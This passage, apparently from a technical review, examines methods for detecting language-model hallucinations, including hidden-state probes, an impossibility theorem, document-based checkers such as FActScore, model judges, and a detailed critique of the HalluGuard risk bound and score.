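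To get labelled examples, the researchers used more than 20,000 prompts that ask for detailed answers about specialized topics, notable people, research literature and landmark US court cases. They then had Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model with web search, pick out the entities in each answer, search for evidence on each entity and label it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". They trained the probes to treat both of the last two labels as hallucinations.

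The labels are useful but noisy. A human annotator who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In a more controlled test, Obeso and colleagues rewrote Wikipedia passages and inserted 904 errors. Claude caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Obeso and colleagues note that material from Wikipedia is probably easier to check than what models usually invent.

The labelling causes a particular problem on obscure subjects, because a true but little-known detail counts as a hallucination if web search can't confirm it. The researchers made this more likely by telling Claude to be sceptical of highly specific or obscure claims and to choose "insufficient information" when it couldn't confirm them. The same process labelled the test data for long answers, so a probe that learned to distrust obscure details in general would get credit for it. The researchers also chose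 famous court cases because models often refused to discuss lesser-known ones. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether a probe can separate truth from error on poorly documented subjects.

They trained two kinds of probe. One is linear, like the formula above, and uses a layer about 95% of the way through the model. The other also adds low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of trainable numbers in the earlier layers, which let training change the hidden states. This improves detection but can alter what the model writes, so training includes a penalty for such changes. An entity's score is the highest score of any token in it, because only part of the entity may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".

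The table gives AUROCs for two Llama models. LongFact contains general requests for detailed answers, and HealthBench contains medical questions. The researchers kept the HealthBench questions and the MATH problems out of training.

| Test set | Model | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| LongFact | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
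| HealthBench | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| HealthBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| MATH | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |
| MATH | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |

The probes do much better than semantic entropy on long answers, although the comparison may put semantic entropy at a disadvantage. Obeso and colleagues measured it by cutting the text off just before each entity, sampling ten continuations and grouping them by meaning. A sentence can often continue in several true ways, which raises the entropy of correct text. The trivia scores also come from an easier test than usual, because the researchers kept only questions that the model got right on all five attempts or wrong on all five.

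The result on mathematics is more surprising because the probes were trained only on factual text. For each of 500 problems, the researchers took the highest probe score on any token as the score for the whole solution. On the 70B model, both probes clearly beat semantic entropy. On the 8B model, the linear probe did no better than semantic entropy, though it needed only one solution instead of ten. Length may explain some of this success, because hard problems tend to need long solutions, and the highest score tends to rise with length. Still, the result suggests the probes can detect some reasoning errors as well as false names and dates.

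A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many errors. At a threshold that flags 10% of supported entities, the best probe on the 70B model caught 72% of hallucinated ones in LongFact. In an answer with 80 supported entities and 20 hallucinated ones, that means about 14 correct flags, 8 false alarms and 6 misses. Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop the model whenever a token scored as too likely to be hallucinated. They tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. Without the probe, the 70B model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping it early improved accuracy on the questions it did answer, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. The researchers conclude that the probes aren't yet reliable enough for practical use.

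Probes that look for false entities can also miss false relations between real ones. A model may say that a scientist joined the National Academy of Sciences in a certain year when she was never a member. The academy and the year are real, but the link to her is false. Claude sometimes handled such cases by labelling a whole phrase, which helps but makes it less clear what the probe learns to detect.

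### Whether a detector needs labelled errors

All these probes need labelled errors, which take a lot of work to collect. Obeso and colleagues tried training probes only on short trivia answers, which are much easier to label, but these probes scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. True statements are even easier to collect, since encyclopedias contain so many, but Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that, in an idealized setting, a detector trained on true statements alone usually can't work.

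The setting is a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements that are true in it. (These sets are called "languages" in the sense of formal language theory, not human languages.) One of these sets, K, describes the actual world, and G is the set of statements that the model can produce. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. The detector is not told which world is actual. At each step it receives a true statement, and every true statement turns up eventually. It can also check whether a given statement belongs to a given world, or to G. It then outputs a verdict on whether the model hallucinates, and it succeeds if its verdicts are right from some point onwards.

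Karbasi and colleagues prove that such a detector exists exactly when one can work out which world is actual from true statements alone. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 which collections of worlds allow this, and very few do. A true statement rules out only the worlds in which it is false, so no number of true statements can rule out a world in which all of them hold and some false statements do too.

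For example, suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world n only the first n are true, and in one further world they all are. The model will assert any of them, so it hallucinates in every world except the last. An adversary shows the detector the statements in order until it guesses that the model doesn't hallucinate, which it must eventually do because all the statements might be true. The adversary then repeats the latest statement until the detector guesses that the model does hallucinate, which it must eventually do because all the later statements might be false. Then the adversary resumes with new statements. The detector keeps changing its guess forever, even though it is eventually shown every statement and the model never says anything false.

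(The paper's own example has world i consist of the multiples of i, and claims that no detector exists for it. This looks like a slip, because the smallest number shown so far will eventually be i itself, which identifies the world. The theorem doesn't depend on the example.)

With labelled errors, the detector can succeed for any countable list of worlds, provided it eventually sees every possible statement labelled true or false. It checks whether the model can produce any statement labelled false, and reports a hallucination once it finds one. This is close to looking up the answer, since every falsehood eventually gets a label. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels are enough and how incorrect labels would affect the result. In the proof's procedure, one true statement mislabelled as false could make the detector permanently report hallucinations in a model that makes no errors.

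The theorem has limited implications for real detectors. It concerns whether a model ever hallucinates, which is hardly in doubt for any current model, but users need to know which answers are wrong. Karbasi and colleagues argue that detection must be even harder in practice, because they assume clean data and unlimited computing power. But they also require the detector to be right in every possible world, while a useful detector only has to rank most errors above most right answers. Their detector also can't use token probabilities or hidden states. Semantic entropy catches many mistakes even though it needs labelled errors only to choose a threshold. The positive result also doesn't guarantee that a probe trained on errors about famous court cases will work on obscure ones.

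### Access to the model

A probe needs hidden states, so customers of a closed model can't run one on it. They could instead pass the finished text through an open model and run a probe there. Obeso and colleagues tested this with five open models and found that a probe's AUROC was typically only 0.02–0.04 lower on answers written by another model than on answers written by the model it reads. This is more promising than using a second model's token probabilities, which barely beat chance in the SelfCheckGPT experiment. The result also suggests that much of what these probes detect is a property of the text rather than the internal uncertainty of the model that wrote it.

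The probes did worse on answers from larger models than on those from smaller ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may lack the knowledge to recognize some true statements a larger one makes. If so, the workaround will probably be least reliable on obscure facts that only the larger model has learned.

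## Checking claims against documents when few documents exist

A detector that compares an answer with outside documents doesn't depend on what any model has learned, but it needs a document that covers the claim. For many subjects, nobody has written one, or the software can't find it.

### From a biography to a score

The standard procedure dates from 2023. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, wanted to measure the accuracy of long texts, where one sentence often mixes truth and error. Their method splits a text into short claims with one piece of information each, retrieves passages about the subject from a chosen source such as Wikipedia, and decides whether the source supports each claim. The score of a text y is

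f(y) = (number of claims in y that the source supports) / (number of claims in y)

A model's overall score is the average score of the texts it writes, excluding any prompts it declines to answer. The formula assumes that whether the source supports a claim is never debatable, that all claims matter equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. It also doesn't penalize omissions, so a model can raise its score by writing less.

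Suppose a model writes this about a botanist made up for this example: "Elsa Marchetti was an Italian botanist, born in Turin in 1902. She trained at Bologna and directed the botanical garden in Padua." The only article about her reads, in full, "Elsa Marchetti (born Turin, 1904) was an Italian botanist who catalogued alpine mosses."

| Claim | Article | Verdict | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was Italian | Agrees | Supported | True |
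| She was a botanist | Agrees | Supported | True |
| She was born in Turin | Agrees | Supported | True |
| She was born in 1902 | Gives 1904 | Not supported | False |
| She trained at Bologna | No mention | Not supported | True |
| She directed the garden in Padua | No mention | Not supported | False |

The text scores 3/6, or 50%, although four of the six claims are true. Used as a detector, the checker flags both false claims and one true claim.

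Min and colleagues first had human reviewers check the claims in language models' biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. ChatGPT scored 58% overall, but its score fell from 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the least mentioned. PerplexityAI, which searches the web before answering, scored 71.5%, and its score also fell by about half for less frequently mentioned people.

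Human checking cost $4 per biography, so the researchers automated it. For each model they tested, their best automatic checker came within two percentage points of the human score. This is weaker evidence that the checker detects hallucinations well than it seems, because wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out in an average. A version that used ChatGPT as the judge was more accurate on individual claims, but its average was often further from the human one because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims.

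### A small model trained to check

Newer checkers use models trained for the task. Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) built one with 4 billion parameters, small enough for a company to run on its own machines. It is called HalluGuard but is unrelated to the work of the same name by Zeng and colleagues. Given a document and a claim, the model writes out some reasoning, labels the claim "grounded" or "hallucinated" and justifies the label from the document.

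Its training data is synthetic. In a 2025 preprint, Bergeron and colleagues describe filtering 250,000 English web pages down to 86,024. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote each page in one of 18 styles and wrote one claim about it. Half of the claims followed from the page, a quarter contradicted it and a quarter went beyond it. A large model and a very small one then judged each claim. After further filtering, 75,360 pairs of judgments remained, and the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to prefer the large model's judgment in each pair.

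The checker reached an overall balanced accuracy of 77.1% on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people have marked whether a document supports a claim. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinated claims that the checker flags and the share of grounded claims that it passes. GPT-4o reached 75.9%, and guessing gives 50%. On RAGTruth, the dataset closest to a system that answers from retrieved documents, the checker reached 84.4%, compared with 84.0% for a specialized model with 7 billion parameters.

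The preprint reports that an earlier version, with almost the same score on RAGTruth, caught 984 of 1,266 hallucinated claims and wrongly flagged 1,396 of 15,045 grounded ones. Because only 8% of the claims were hallucinated, 59% of the flags were false alarms, while 2% of the claims it passed were hallucinated. Scores across datasets ranged from 89% down to 60% on ExpertQA, which contains questions from specialists. None of the 18 models compared scored above 61% on ExpertQA.

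Every item in this benchmark comes with a document, so the scores don't measure how the checker performs when a search finds nothing useful. The checker also gives the same label to a claim that contradicts the document and a claim that the document doesn't mention. Using one label makes sense for a company assistant that should answer only from company files. If the checker were used to test truth, it would reject Marchetti's training at Bologna along with her wrong year of birth.

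### When no passage turns up

Many subjects have no encyclopedia article. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, counted 426,449 rivers in Wikidata. Only 40,914 had an English Wikipedia article, and 17,783 had one that editors hadn't marked as a stub. They had to leave out stubs and very short articles because these gave a checker too little to work with. Even the "rare" subjects in such tests are therefore better documented than most subjects.

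Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, reached more obscure subjects by letting a model choose them. They had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with the engineer Vannevar Bush and following the links in each article to new subjects. Wikipedia had articles on 92% of the subjects two links from Bush and 51% of those six links away. They also searched 133 selected websites for 433 subjects that Wikipedia lacked, and found nothing usable for 28% of those subjects.

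The shortage of documents is worse in languages with small Wikipedias. In *FactNet* (2026), a collection of facts and supporting evidence from Wikidata and Wikipedia, the 71 languages with at least 100,000 Wikipedia articles supply 84.3% of the units of evidence, while the 151 languages with fewer than 10,000 supply 2.9%. *Multi-FAct* (2024) tested non-English Wikipedias as the source for FActScore and found that longer articles gave more accurate scores.

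A checker can also miss a document that exists. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which retrievers that match texts by learned representations of meaning did far worse than a standard keyword search on simple questions about particular people, places and things. These retrievers worked well mainly for names that were common in their training data. A retriever added to a model that knows little about obscure subjects may therefore have the same weakness as the model.

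### Namesakes and errors in the source

Sometimes the search finds a page about a different person with the same name. For example, a model may claim that the botanist Elsa Marchetti was born in Turin and trained at Bologna. If the search returns a page about a singer called Elsa Marchetti who also trained at Bologna, the checker may count the claim about the botanist's training as supported for the wrong reason. If the page says the singer came from Naples, the checker may treat it as contradicting the claim that the botanist was born in Turin.

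When several subjects share a name, retrievers are more likely to fetch the wrong documents for the less famous ones. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (2021) tested retrievers on three tasks, including fact checking, using queries with enough detail to tell apart entities that share a name. All the retrievers were about twice as likely to fetch wrong documents for less popular entities as for the most popular one with the same name. Braslavski and colleagues point out that shared names are also more common among obscure subjects. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers, and 3,293 river names in their data belong to more than one river.

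The source can be wrong. Perhaps Marchetti was born in 1902 and the article has the wrong year. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims by PerplexityAI that their annotators had rejected, and attributed one rejection to an error in Wikipedia. Braslavski and colleagues found that Wikidata listed the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long, while Wikipedia listed it as 156 miles. These are isolated cases, and no published experiment seems to measure how often sources are wrong about obscure subjects compared with famous ones. Pages with fewer readers tend to have fewer edits, so mistakes may last longer there.

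### "Unsupported" and "false"

FActScore has only two verdicts for a relevant claim, so it treats a claim that the source doesn't mention the same way as one that the source contradicts. Saeed and Razniewski used three: supported, refuted and insufficient evidence. In a random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, 68.4% of claims were supported, 1.2% were refuted and 30.5% had insufficient evidence. With two verdicts, nearly a third of the claims would have counted as errors, although Wikipedia contradicted very few of them.

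The unsettled share grows with distance from the starting point. All the figures below are for subjects that have a Wikipedia article.

| Links from Vannevar Bush | Supported | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| Four | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| Six | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model doesn't produce more falsehoods about remote subjects, and that the evidence is too limited to confirm its true claims. The figures don't establish this. If the verdicts are right, the share of true claims lies between 85% and 99% at two links and between 56% and 99% at six. A checker can refute a claim only if it has a passage that conflicts with it, and thin articles contain few such passages. If the model produced more false details about remote subjects, many of them would also be left unsettled.

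Human annotators face the same difficulty. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that annotators had rejected, and found that seven were rejected mainly because nothing on the subject's Wikipedia page confirmed them. One was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charity, which could easily be true without appearing on his page. In three other cases the annotators were mistaken, typically because the subject's own page didn't mention the fact.

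Adding a third verdict helps only if the judge uses it properly. A person reviewed 99 verdicts from the *LLMpedia* experiment, 33 of each kind, and found only 24 of the claims refuted, compared with the judge's 33. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports a similar bias on AVeriTeC, a set of claims whose evidence is often scattered across several documents. Models chose "refutes" too often, even though they could answer that there wasn't enough evidence or that the evidence conflicted.

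### How much of the decline is real

A model can score lower on obscure subjects because it makes more errors or because the checker has fewer documents to compare its claims with. Braslavski and colleagues provide some evidence on both explanations. They had three models write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and cars, and ranked these subjects by visits to their English Wikipedia pages. They checked the same texts against different collections of documents. The table gives the share of GPT-5's claims about rivers that the checker counted as supported.

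| Language and popularity | The river's own article | Article plus search results |
|---|---|---|
| English, most popular | 74% | 66% |
| English, least popular | 50% | 53% |
| Chinese, most popular | 50% | 37% |
| Chinese, least popular | 35% | 15% |

Both columns use the same texts, so the differences between them come entirely from the checker. Extra documents can reduce the apparent support because the judge sees only the five passages that the software ranks highest, and irrelevant passages can push out useful ones. Braslavski and colleagues suspect that the ranking works worse in Chinese. For the least popular rivers in Chinese, adding search results removes more than half of the apparent support.

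The checker has other problems in Chinese. When the researchers translated the original FActScore claims and their supporting pages, the checker counted 53.9% of the claims as supported, compared with 61.7% for human annotators. Missing documents can't explain this gap, because the supporting pages were provided with the claims. Even the basic procedure is noisy. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) found that FActScore sometimes gives a text less than 100% when checking it against itself.

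Still, the models make more mistakes on obscure rivers. Braslavski and colleagues extracted river lengths from the models' English answers and compared them with Wikidata, which avoids the problem of articles that don't mention a claim. GPT-5's typical error (the root mean square) was 51 km for the most popular rivers and 99 km for the least popular, even though popular rivers are generally longer. Missing documents therefore account for at most part of the decline in scores, but nobody has separated their effect from that of real mistakes for whole texts.

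### Judges without documents

When there are no documents, a developer can ask a language model whether a claim is true. Researchers also use this method to label benchmarks. Min and colleagues tested it by having ChatGPT check biographies written by InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. ChatGPT accepted 82% of the claims, while human annotators using Wikipedia found support for only 42.5%. When given retrieved passages, ChatGPT accepted 48%.

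Current models are better but still uneven. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models insert errors into true passages from Wikipedia and question-answering datasets, then asked 14 models to judge a balanced mix of altered and unaltered passages. A judge could answer "uncertain", which counted as half right. On the English passages, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85% and GPT-5.4 scored 71%. Most of the others scored between 50% and 70%, and guessing would give 50%. Finding the exact error was harder for almost every model.

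The researchers also wrote encyclopedia-style descriptions of things that don't exist. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" for 93% of the English ones and, by its reported recall, flagged the remaining 7%. The much smaller Qwen3-8B flagged about 95%, but this is less impressive given that it scored only 54% on the ordinary passages, where it almost never answered "uncertain". As with the probes of Obeso and colleagues, a model could score well here by distrusting anything obscure, because the set contains no descriptions of real but little-known subjects.

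Web search results improved the judges' detection, location and correction of hallucinations on average across five Qwen3 models, usually by more than extended reasoning did, though stronger models gained less. Qiu and colleagues warn that search results can be incomplete or poorly matched to the claim, which is most likely to be a problem on poorly documented subjects, where judges most need them.

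### Whether a judge shares the writer's gaps

A judge without documents has to rely on its own training, so it may lack the same facts as the model it is judging. Across 14 models, Qiu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between how accurately a model described subjects in Chinese and how accurately it located inserted errors. They attribute this mainly to factual knowledge, which both tasks require. But general ability could explain some of the correlation, and the correlation doesn't show that a judge misses the particular errors it would make itself.

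The older ChatGPT experiment is more suggestive. Human annotators judged 42.5% of InstructGPT's claims, 58% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of PerplexityAI's to be supported. When ChatGPT checked the claims without documents, it accepted 82%, 90% and 75% respectively, so it gave the most accurate system the lowest score. One possible explanation is that ChatGPT was more likely to accept claims that it or a related model would make than details that PerplexityAI had found on the web. PerplexityAI's text also differed in other ways, such as copying irrelevant search results, so the experiment is only weak evidence for this explanation.

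Kim, Garg and colleagues found that different models' errors are correlated, which suggests that even a judge model from another company would share some of the writing model's gaps in knowledge. None of these experiments tests this directly. A direct test would have several models write about the same obscure subjects and judge one another's claims, and would separately check which facts each judge knew.

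## HalluGuard: one score for both sources of error

The detectors described so far flag suspect answers without showing what caused the error. Knowing the cause would help, because software can look up a fact that a model lacks, while a calculation error may only need a second attempt. Zeng and colleagues, who presented their detector HalluGuard at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, argue that treating all hallucinations alike hides where to intervene. They derive a single score, designed to capture both data-driven and reasoning-driven errors, from a mathematical limit on how wrong an answer can be.

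### Splitting an error in two

The derivation begins with an encoder, which turns a text into a vector. Let u* be the vector for the true answer and u_h the vector for the model's output. E[u_h] is the average over everything the model might output for that question, weighted by probability. Then

‖u* − u_h‖ ≤ ‖u* − E[u_h]‖ + ‖u_h − E[u_h]‖

where the double bars stand for distance. This is the triangle inequality: a detour through a third point never makes a journey shorter. Zeng and colleagues call the first distance on the right the data-driven term and the second the reasoning-driven term.

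The inequality holds for any three points, so it can't justify those names. In their proof, the researchers also call the two parts bias and variance, which are more accurate names. Bias is how far the model's average output is from the truth, and variance is how far one output is from that average. Either cause of error can produce either part.

In the earlier example of 5 + 5 × 5, we can treat the numerical answer as a one-dimensional vector. If the model adds first every time, its output and its average are both 50, while the correct answer is 30. The data-driven term is then 20 and the reasoning-driven term is 0, even though the mistake is one of reasoning. If the model adds first only half the time, its average is 40, and both terms are 10 whether the answer is right or wrong. The sum on the right-hand side is therefore 20 for a correct answer as well as for one that is off by 20.

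Now suppose a model has no information about a little-known botanist's birthday and picks one of 365 dates at random. If each date has its own axis, any two dates are equally far apart, and the average output is a point with 1/365 on every axis. That point is √(1 − 1/365), or about 0.999, away from both the true date and any output. Half of the total therefore counts as reasoning-driven, although the model did no reasoning. The proportion also depends on the encoder. If the vectors are the numbers 1 to 365 and the botanist was born on 2 July, day 183, the average output is exactly right and the whole error counts as reasoning-driven.

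The inequality separates steady errors from varying ones. Tan and colleagues made much the same distinction when they tested semantic entropy, but they didn't attribute each kind of error to a cause. Software that took the labels literally might sometimes respond wrongly, for example by asking the model to try the botanist's birthday again when the only remedy is to look it up.

### The neural tangent kernel

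To connect the two distances with properties of the model, Zeng and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, a tool from the theory of how neural networks learn. For a network with parameters θ that gives output f(x, θ) for input x, the kernel compares two inputs:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇_θ f(x, θ) · ∇_θ f(x′, θ)

The gradient ∇_θ f(x, θ) lists how much the output for x would change if each parameter increased slightly. The dot product of the gradients for two inputs is large when the same changes in parameters move both outputs in the same direction. Training the network on one input then strongly affects its output for the other.

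For example, the model f(x) = ax + b has two parameters, a and b, so its gradient at x is (x, 1) and its kernel is Θ(x, x′) = xx′ + 1. A small training step at x = 3 might raise a by 0.03 and b by 0.01, which raises the output at 3 by 0.10. The same step raises the output at 2 by 0.07, because Θ(2, 3) is 7, and lowers the output at −1 by 0.02, because Θ(−1, 3) is −2.

In the theoretical limit of an infinitely wide network, the kernel stays nearly constant throughout training, so theorists can replace the training process with a much simpler one that they know how to analyse. Real language models have finite width, so these results apply to them only approximately.

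The kernel values for every pair in a group of inputs form a table called a Gram matrix. Its eigenvalues measure how far the gradients extend in different directions. HalluGuard uses the determinant, which is the product of the eigenvalues, and the condition number κ, which is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. In the example, the inputs 2 and 3 have similar gradients, so their matrix has a small determinant (1) and a large condition number (223). The gradients for 2 and −1 are less alike, and their matrix has a determinant of 9 and a condition number of about 3.

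### The Hallucination Risk Bound

Zeng and colleagues replace each distance in the split with an upper limit. They call the result the Hallucination Risk Bound. With N for the number of sampled answers, it is

‖u* − u_h‖ ≤ (1 + k_pt log O(P, L) + k · ε_mismatch / Signal_k) · inf ‖u* − u‖ + N · exp(−Nε²/C) · α(e^(βT) − 1)

The first product is the limit on the data-driven term and the second is the limit on the reasoning-driven term.

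| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| inf ‖u* − u‖ | Distance from the truth to the nearest point in U_h, the set of outputs within the model's reach |
| P, L | Number of parameters and length of the prompt |
| ε_mismatch | Mismatch between training and the task, as a distance between distributions of text |
| Signal_k | How strongly the task shows up in the kernel's k largest directions |
| N | Number of sampled answers |
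| ε | An error tolerance |
| β | Rate at which a small disturbance grows with each token |
| T | Length of the output in tokens |
| k_pt, k, C, α | Constants that depend on the task and the model |

The first half grows when the task differs a lot from the training data or is only weakly represented in the kernel. The second half grows with the answer's length, T. If β is 0.05, the factor e^(βT) − 1 is 1.7 for an answer of 20 tokens and 147 for one of 100. Zeng and colleagues conclude that reasoning-driven hallucinations grow exponentially with length. The bound can't establish this, because an upper bound may grow quickly while the actual errors stay far below it.

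There is a more basic problem, which is that the bound doesn't follow from the three assumptions stated with it. (These require, roughly, that averages exist, that small edits to a text move its vector only a limited distance, and that outputs respond smoothly to small disturbances.)

The problem in the first half is the set U_h. The paper first defines it as the space into which the encoder maps every text, including the true answer. The distance from the truth to the nearest point in U_h is then zero, so the bound makes the data-driven term zero for every question. Later the paper describes U_h as only the part of the space that the model can reach under small disturbances, which avoids this. But it then relies on Céa's lemma, a result from numerical analysis that applies to approximations produced by a particular kind of projection and guarantees that they are worse than the best available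 one by at most a fixed factor. The appendix simply assumes that the model's average output is such an approximation. The assumption fails for a model that could easily produce 30 but always produces 50, which is the sort of error the data-driven term ought to measure.

The second half treats a probability as a distance. The proof uses a concentration inequality, which limits the probability of a large deviation from an average. The factor exp(−Nε²/C) has the form of such a probability, but the bound multiplies the size of the deviation by it. N · exp(−Nε²/C) shrinks towards zero as N grows, which would imply that drawing enough samples makes each answer match the average. Drawing more birthday guesses does stabilise their average, but a single guess, which is what the user sees, stays 0.999 away from the expected output however many others the software draws.

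The researchers' test provides little evidence for the bound. They simulated errors by adding a small amount of random noise to the formula's two components, with answer lengths based on a dataset of snowballing errors. The simulated risk ran nearly parallel to the theoretical curve, as expected, since they built the simulation from the formula. The triangle inequality is sound, but the larger theorem is better read as a motivation for the score than as proof that it works.

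### Three terms that disagree

Nobody can easily compute the quantities in the bound for a large model, so Zeng and colleagues use three stand-ins:

HalluGuard = det(K) + log σ_max − log κ²

K is the Gram matrix, det(K) is its determinant and κ is its condition number. σ_max is the largest factor by which a single generation step can magnify a small change in its input. T steps can therefore magnify a change by at most σ_max^T, which is why log σ_max can stand in for β.

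The score's terms should all rise with risk or all fall with it, so that the score can rank answers. The table shows what the derivation implies about each term. The assignment of causes comes from the slides by Zeng and colleagues.

| Term | Cause it should capture | Meaning of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| det(K) | Data-driven | Less risk in the main text, more risk in the appendix |
| log σ_max | Reasoning-driven | More risk |
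| −log κ² | Reasoning-driven | Less risk |

In the main text, the limit on the data-driven error contains det(K) raised to a negative power, so a larger determinant means a smaller error. In the appendix proof, the power is positive, which reverses the relationship. The score's other two terms conflict whichever sign is correct. The researchers argue that instability grows with κ², so they subtract log κ². This makes sense if a high score means a reliable answer, but then the formula should subtract log σ_max too, instead of adding it.

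The condition number κ also belongs to the reasoning-driven part of the score, but in the theory it increases the data-driven limit. It increases that limit because the bracket in the first half of the bound is an upper limit on a ratio that equals κ for the kernel as defined.

Zeng and colleagues recommend rescaling each term before adding them, and they suggest that log det(K) can replace det(K) because the two rank answers identically. This holds for the determinant alone, but adding other terms can change the ranking. Suppose one answer has a determinant of 1 and other terms that sum to 0, while a second has a determinant of 100 and other terms that sum to −10. The scores are 1 and 90 with det(K), but 0 and about −5.4 with log det(K), so the order reverses.

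### What the score probably measures

In the experiments, HalluGuard's matrix appears to record how similar ten hidden states are, rather than the neural tangent kernel described in the theory. The software samples ten answers at a temperature of 0.5 and takes one vector from each, the hidden state of the last token at the middle layer. It clips extreme values, builds the matrix from these vectors and adds 0.001 to each number on the diagonal to keep the calculation stable. Zeng and colleagues report that everything after the sampling takes less than a millisecond. The kernel would require gradients with respect to billions of parameters for ten answers, which would take far longer to compute.

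If so, we can work out how the score behaves in two extreme cases, assuming each vector has length 1. Ten identical answers give one eigenvalue of 10.001 and nine of 0.001. The log determinant is then about −60, and κ is about 10,000, so −log κ² is about −18. If the ten vectors are all at right angles to one another, every eigenvalue is 1.001, and both terms are close to 0. Real answers to one question would fall somewhere in between, with both terms rising as the answers diverge.

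On this account, all three terms can increase with risk. The score would then mostly measure disagreement among samples, much as semantic entropy does, but without grouping answers by meaning. It would also resemble Inside, one of the rival detectors in the experiments, which clips hidden states in a similar way and uses the eigenvalues of their covariance. This would explain why HalluGuard works, but it contradicts Zeng and colleagues' explanation. The determinant would mainly measure spread, which they class as reasoning-driven, and −log κ² would no longer penalize instability.

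One of their own experiments supports this reading. They replaced the model's hidden states with vectors from BERT and two other text encoders, none of which has access to the internals of the model that wrote the answers. With answers by QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, using BERT lowered the AUROC from 0.846 to 0.814 on RAGTruth and from 0.758 to 0.709 on GSM8K, which contains school-level arithmetic problems. Zeng and colleagues take the drop as evidence that their method captures more than the similarity of the final texts. That seems right, but most of the signal remained, so that part must be available from the texts alone.

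Zeng and colleagues say the code is public, so readers can check how the software builds the matrix and which sign each term has.

### Accuracy on ten benchmarks

Zeng and colleagues compared HalluGuard with 11 other detectors, including perplexity, semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT, P(True) and FActScore. They used nine open models, from GPT-2 (117 million parameters) to Llama 2 (70 billion). Four of the ten benchmarks test factual answers that can be checked against documents, three require reasoning in several steps, and three contain general instructions or questions likely to draw out false answers. They report that HalluGuard outperformed all the other detectors on each type of task, by up to 8.3 points on reasoning.

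The HalluGuard paper labels the answers in two ways. The first uses ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, and counts an answer as right if it overlaps enough with a reference answer. This can reject a correct answer that uses different words. The second uses a language model as the judge. The table shows the best AUROCs the paper highlights for three benchmarks, and the same model's scores under the judge's labels.

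| Benchmark | Model | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | QwQ-32B | 0.846 | 0.718 |
| MATH-500 | QwQ-32B | 0.818 | 0.688 |
| TruthfulQA | Mistral 7B | 0.771 | 0.636 |

The choice of labels lowers HalluGuard's score by about 0.13 each time, which is more than its usual lead over the next-best method. It still comes first for QwQ-32B on all three benchmarks under the judge's labels. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, it scores only 0.574 with this model, against 0.566 for Inside, and neither score is much better than guessing.

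Several rival methods did worse than guessing under the judge's labels. On the reasoning benchmark with QwQ-32B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.458 and P(True) had 0.444. An occasional result this low could be chance, but repeated ones from established methods suggest a problem with the labels or with how the researchers ran the baselines. It is also unclear how they applied FActScore, which compares claims with documents, to logic problems.

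The published figures contain several inconsistencies:

- The text attributes the 0.818 to MATH-500, but the results table labels the same number BBH, a different set of reasoning problems.
- For GPT-2 on TruthfulQA, three of HalluGuard's four scores are identical to Inside's to two decimal places.
- Two tables give the share of errors that HalluGuard catches on RAGTruth with GPT-2 when it wrongly flags 10% of right answers. One has 64.86% and the other 74.86%.
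- For three of the five models in those tables, HalluGuard's results on TruthfulQA in one are identical to its results on HaluEval, another benchmark, in the other.

These look like copying or labelling mistakes, and they don't show that HalluGuard fails. But they make it hard to rely much on a lead of a few points, especially since many of the comparisons have leads of that size.

### Whether the terms identify the cause

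A detector that could tell the two causes of error apart would be useful even if its overall AUROC were no higher than that of other detectors. The main evidence that HalluGuard can do this is a set of correlations.

| Part of the score | SQuAD | MATH-500 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| det(K) | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| log σ_max − log κ² | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.67 |

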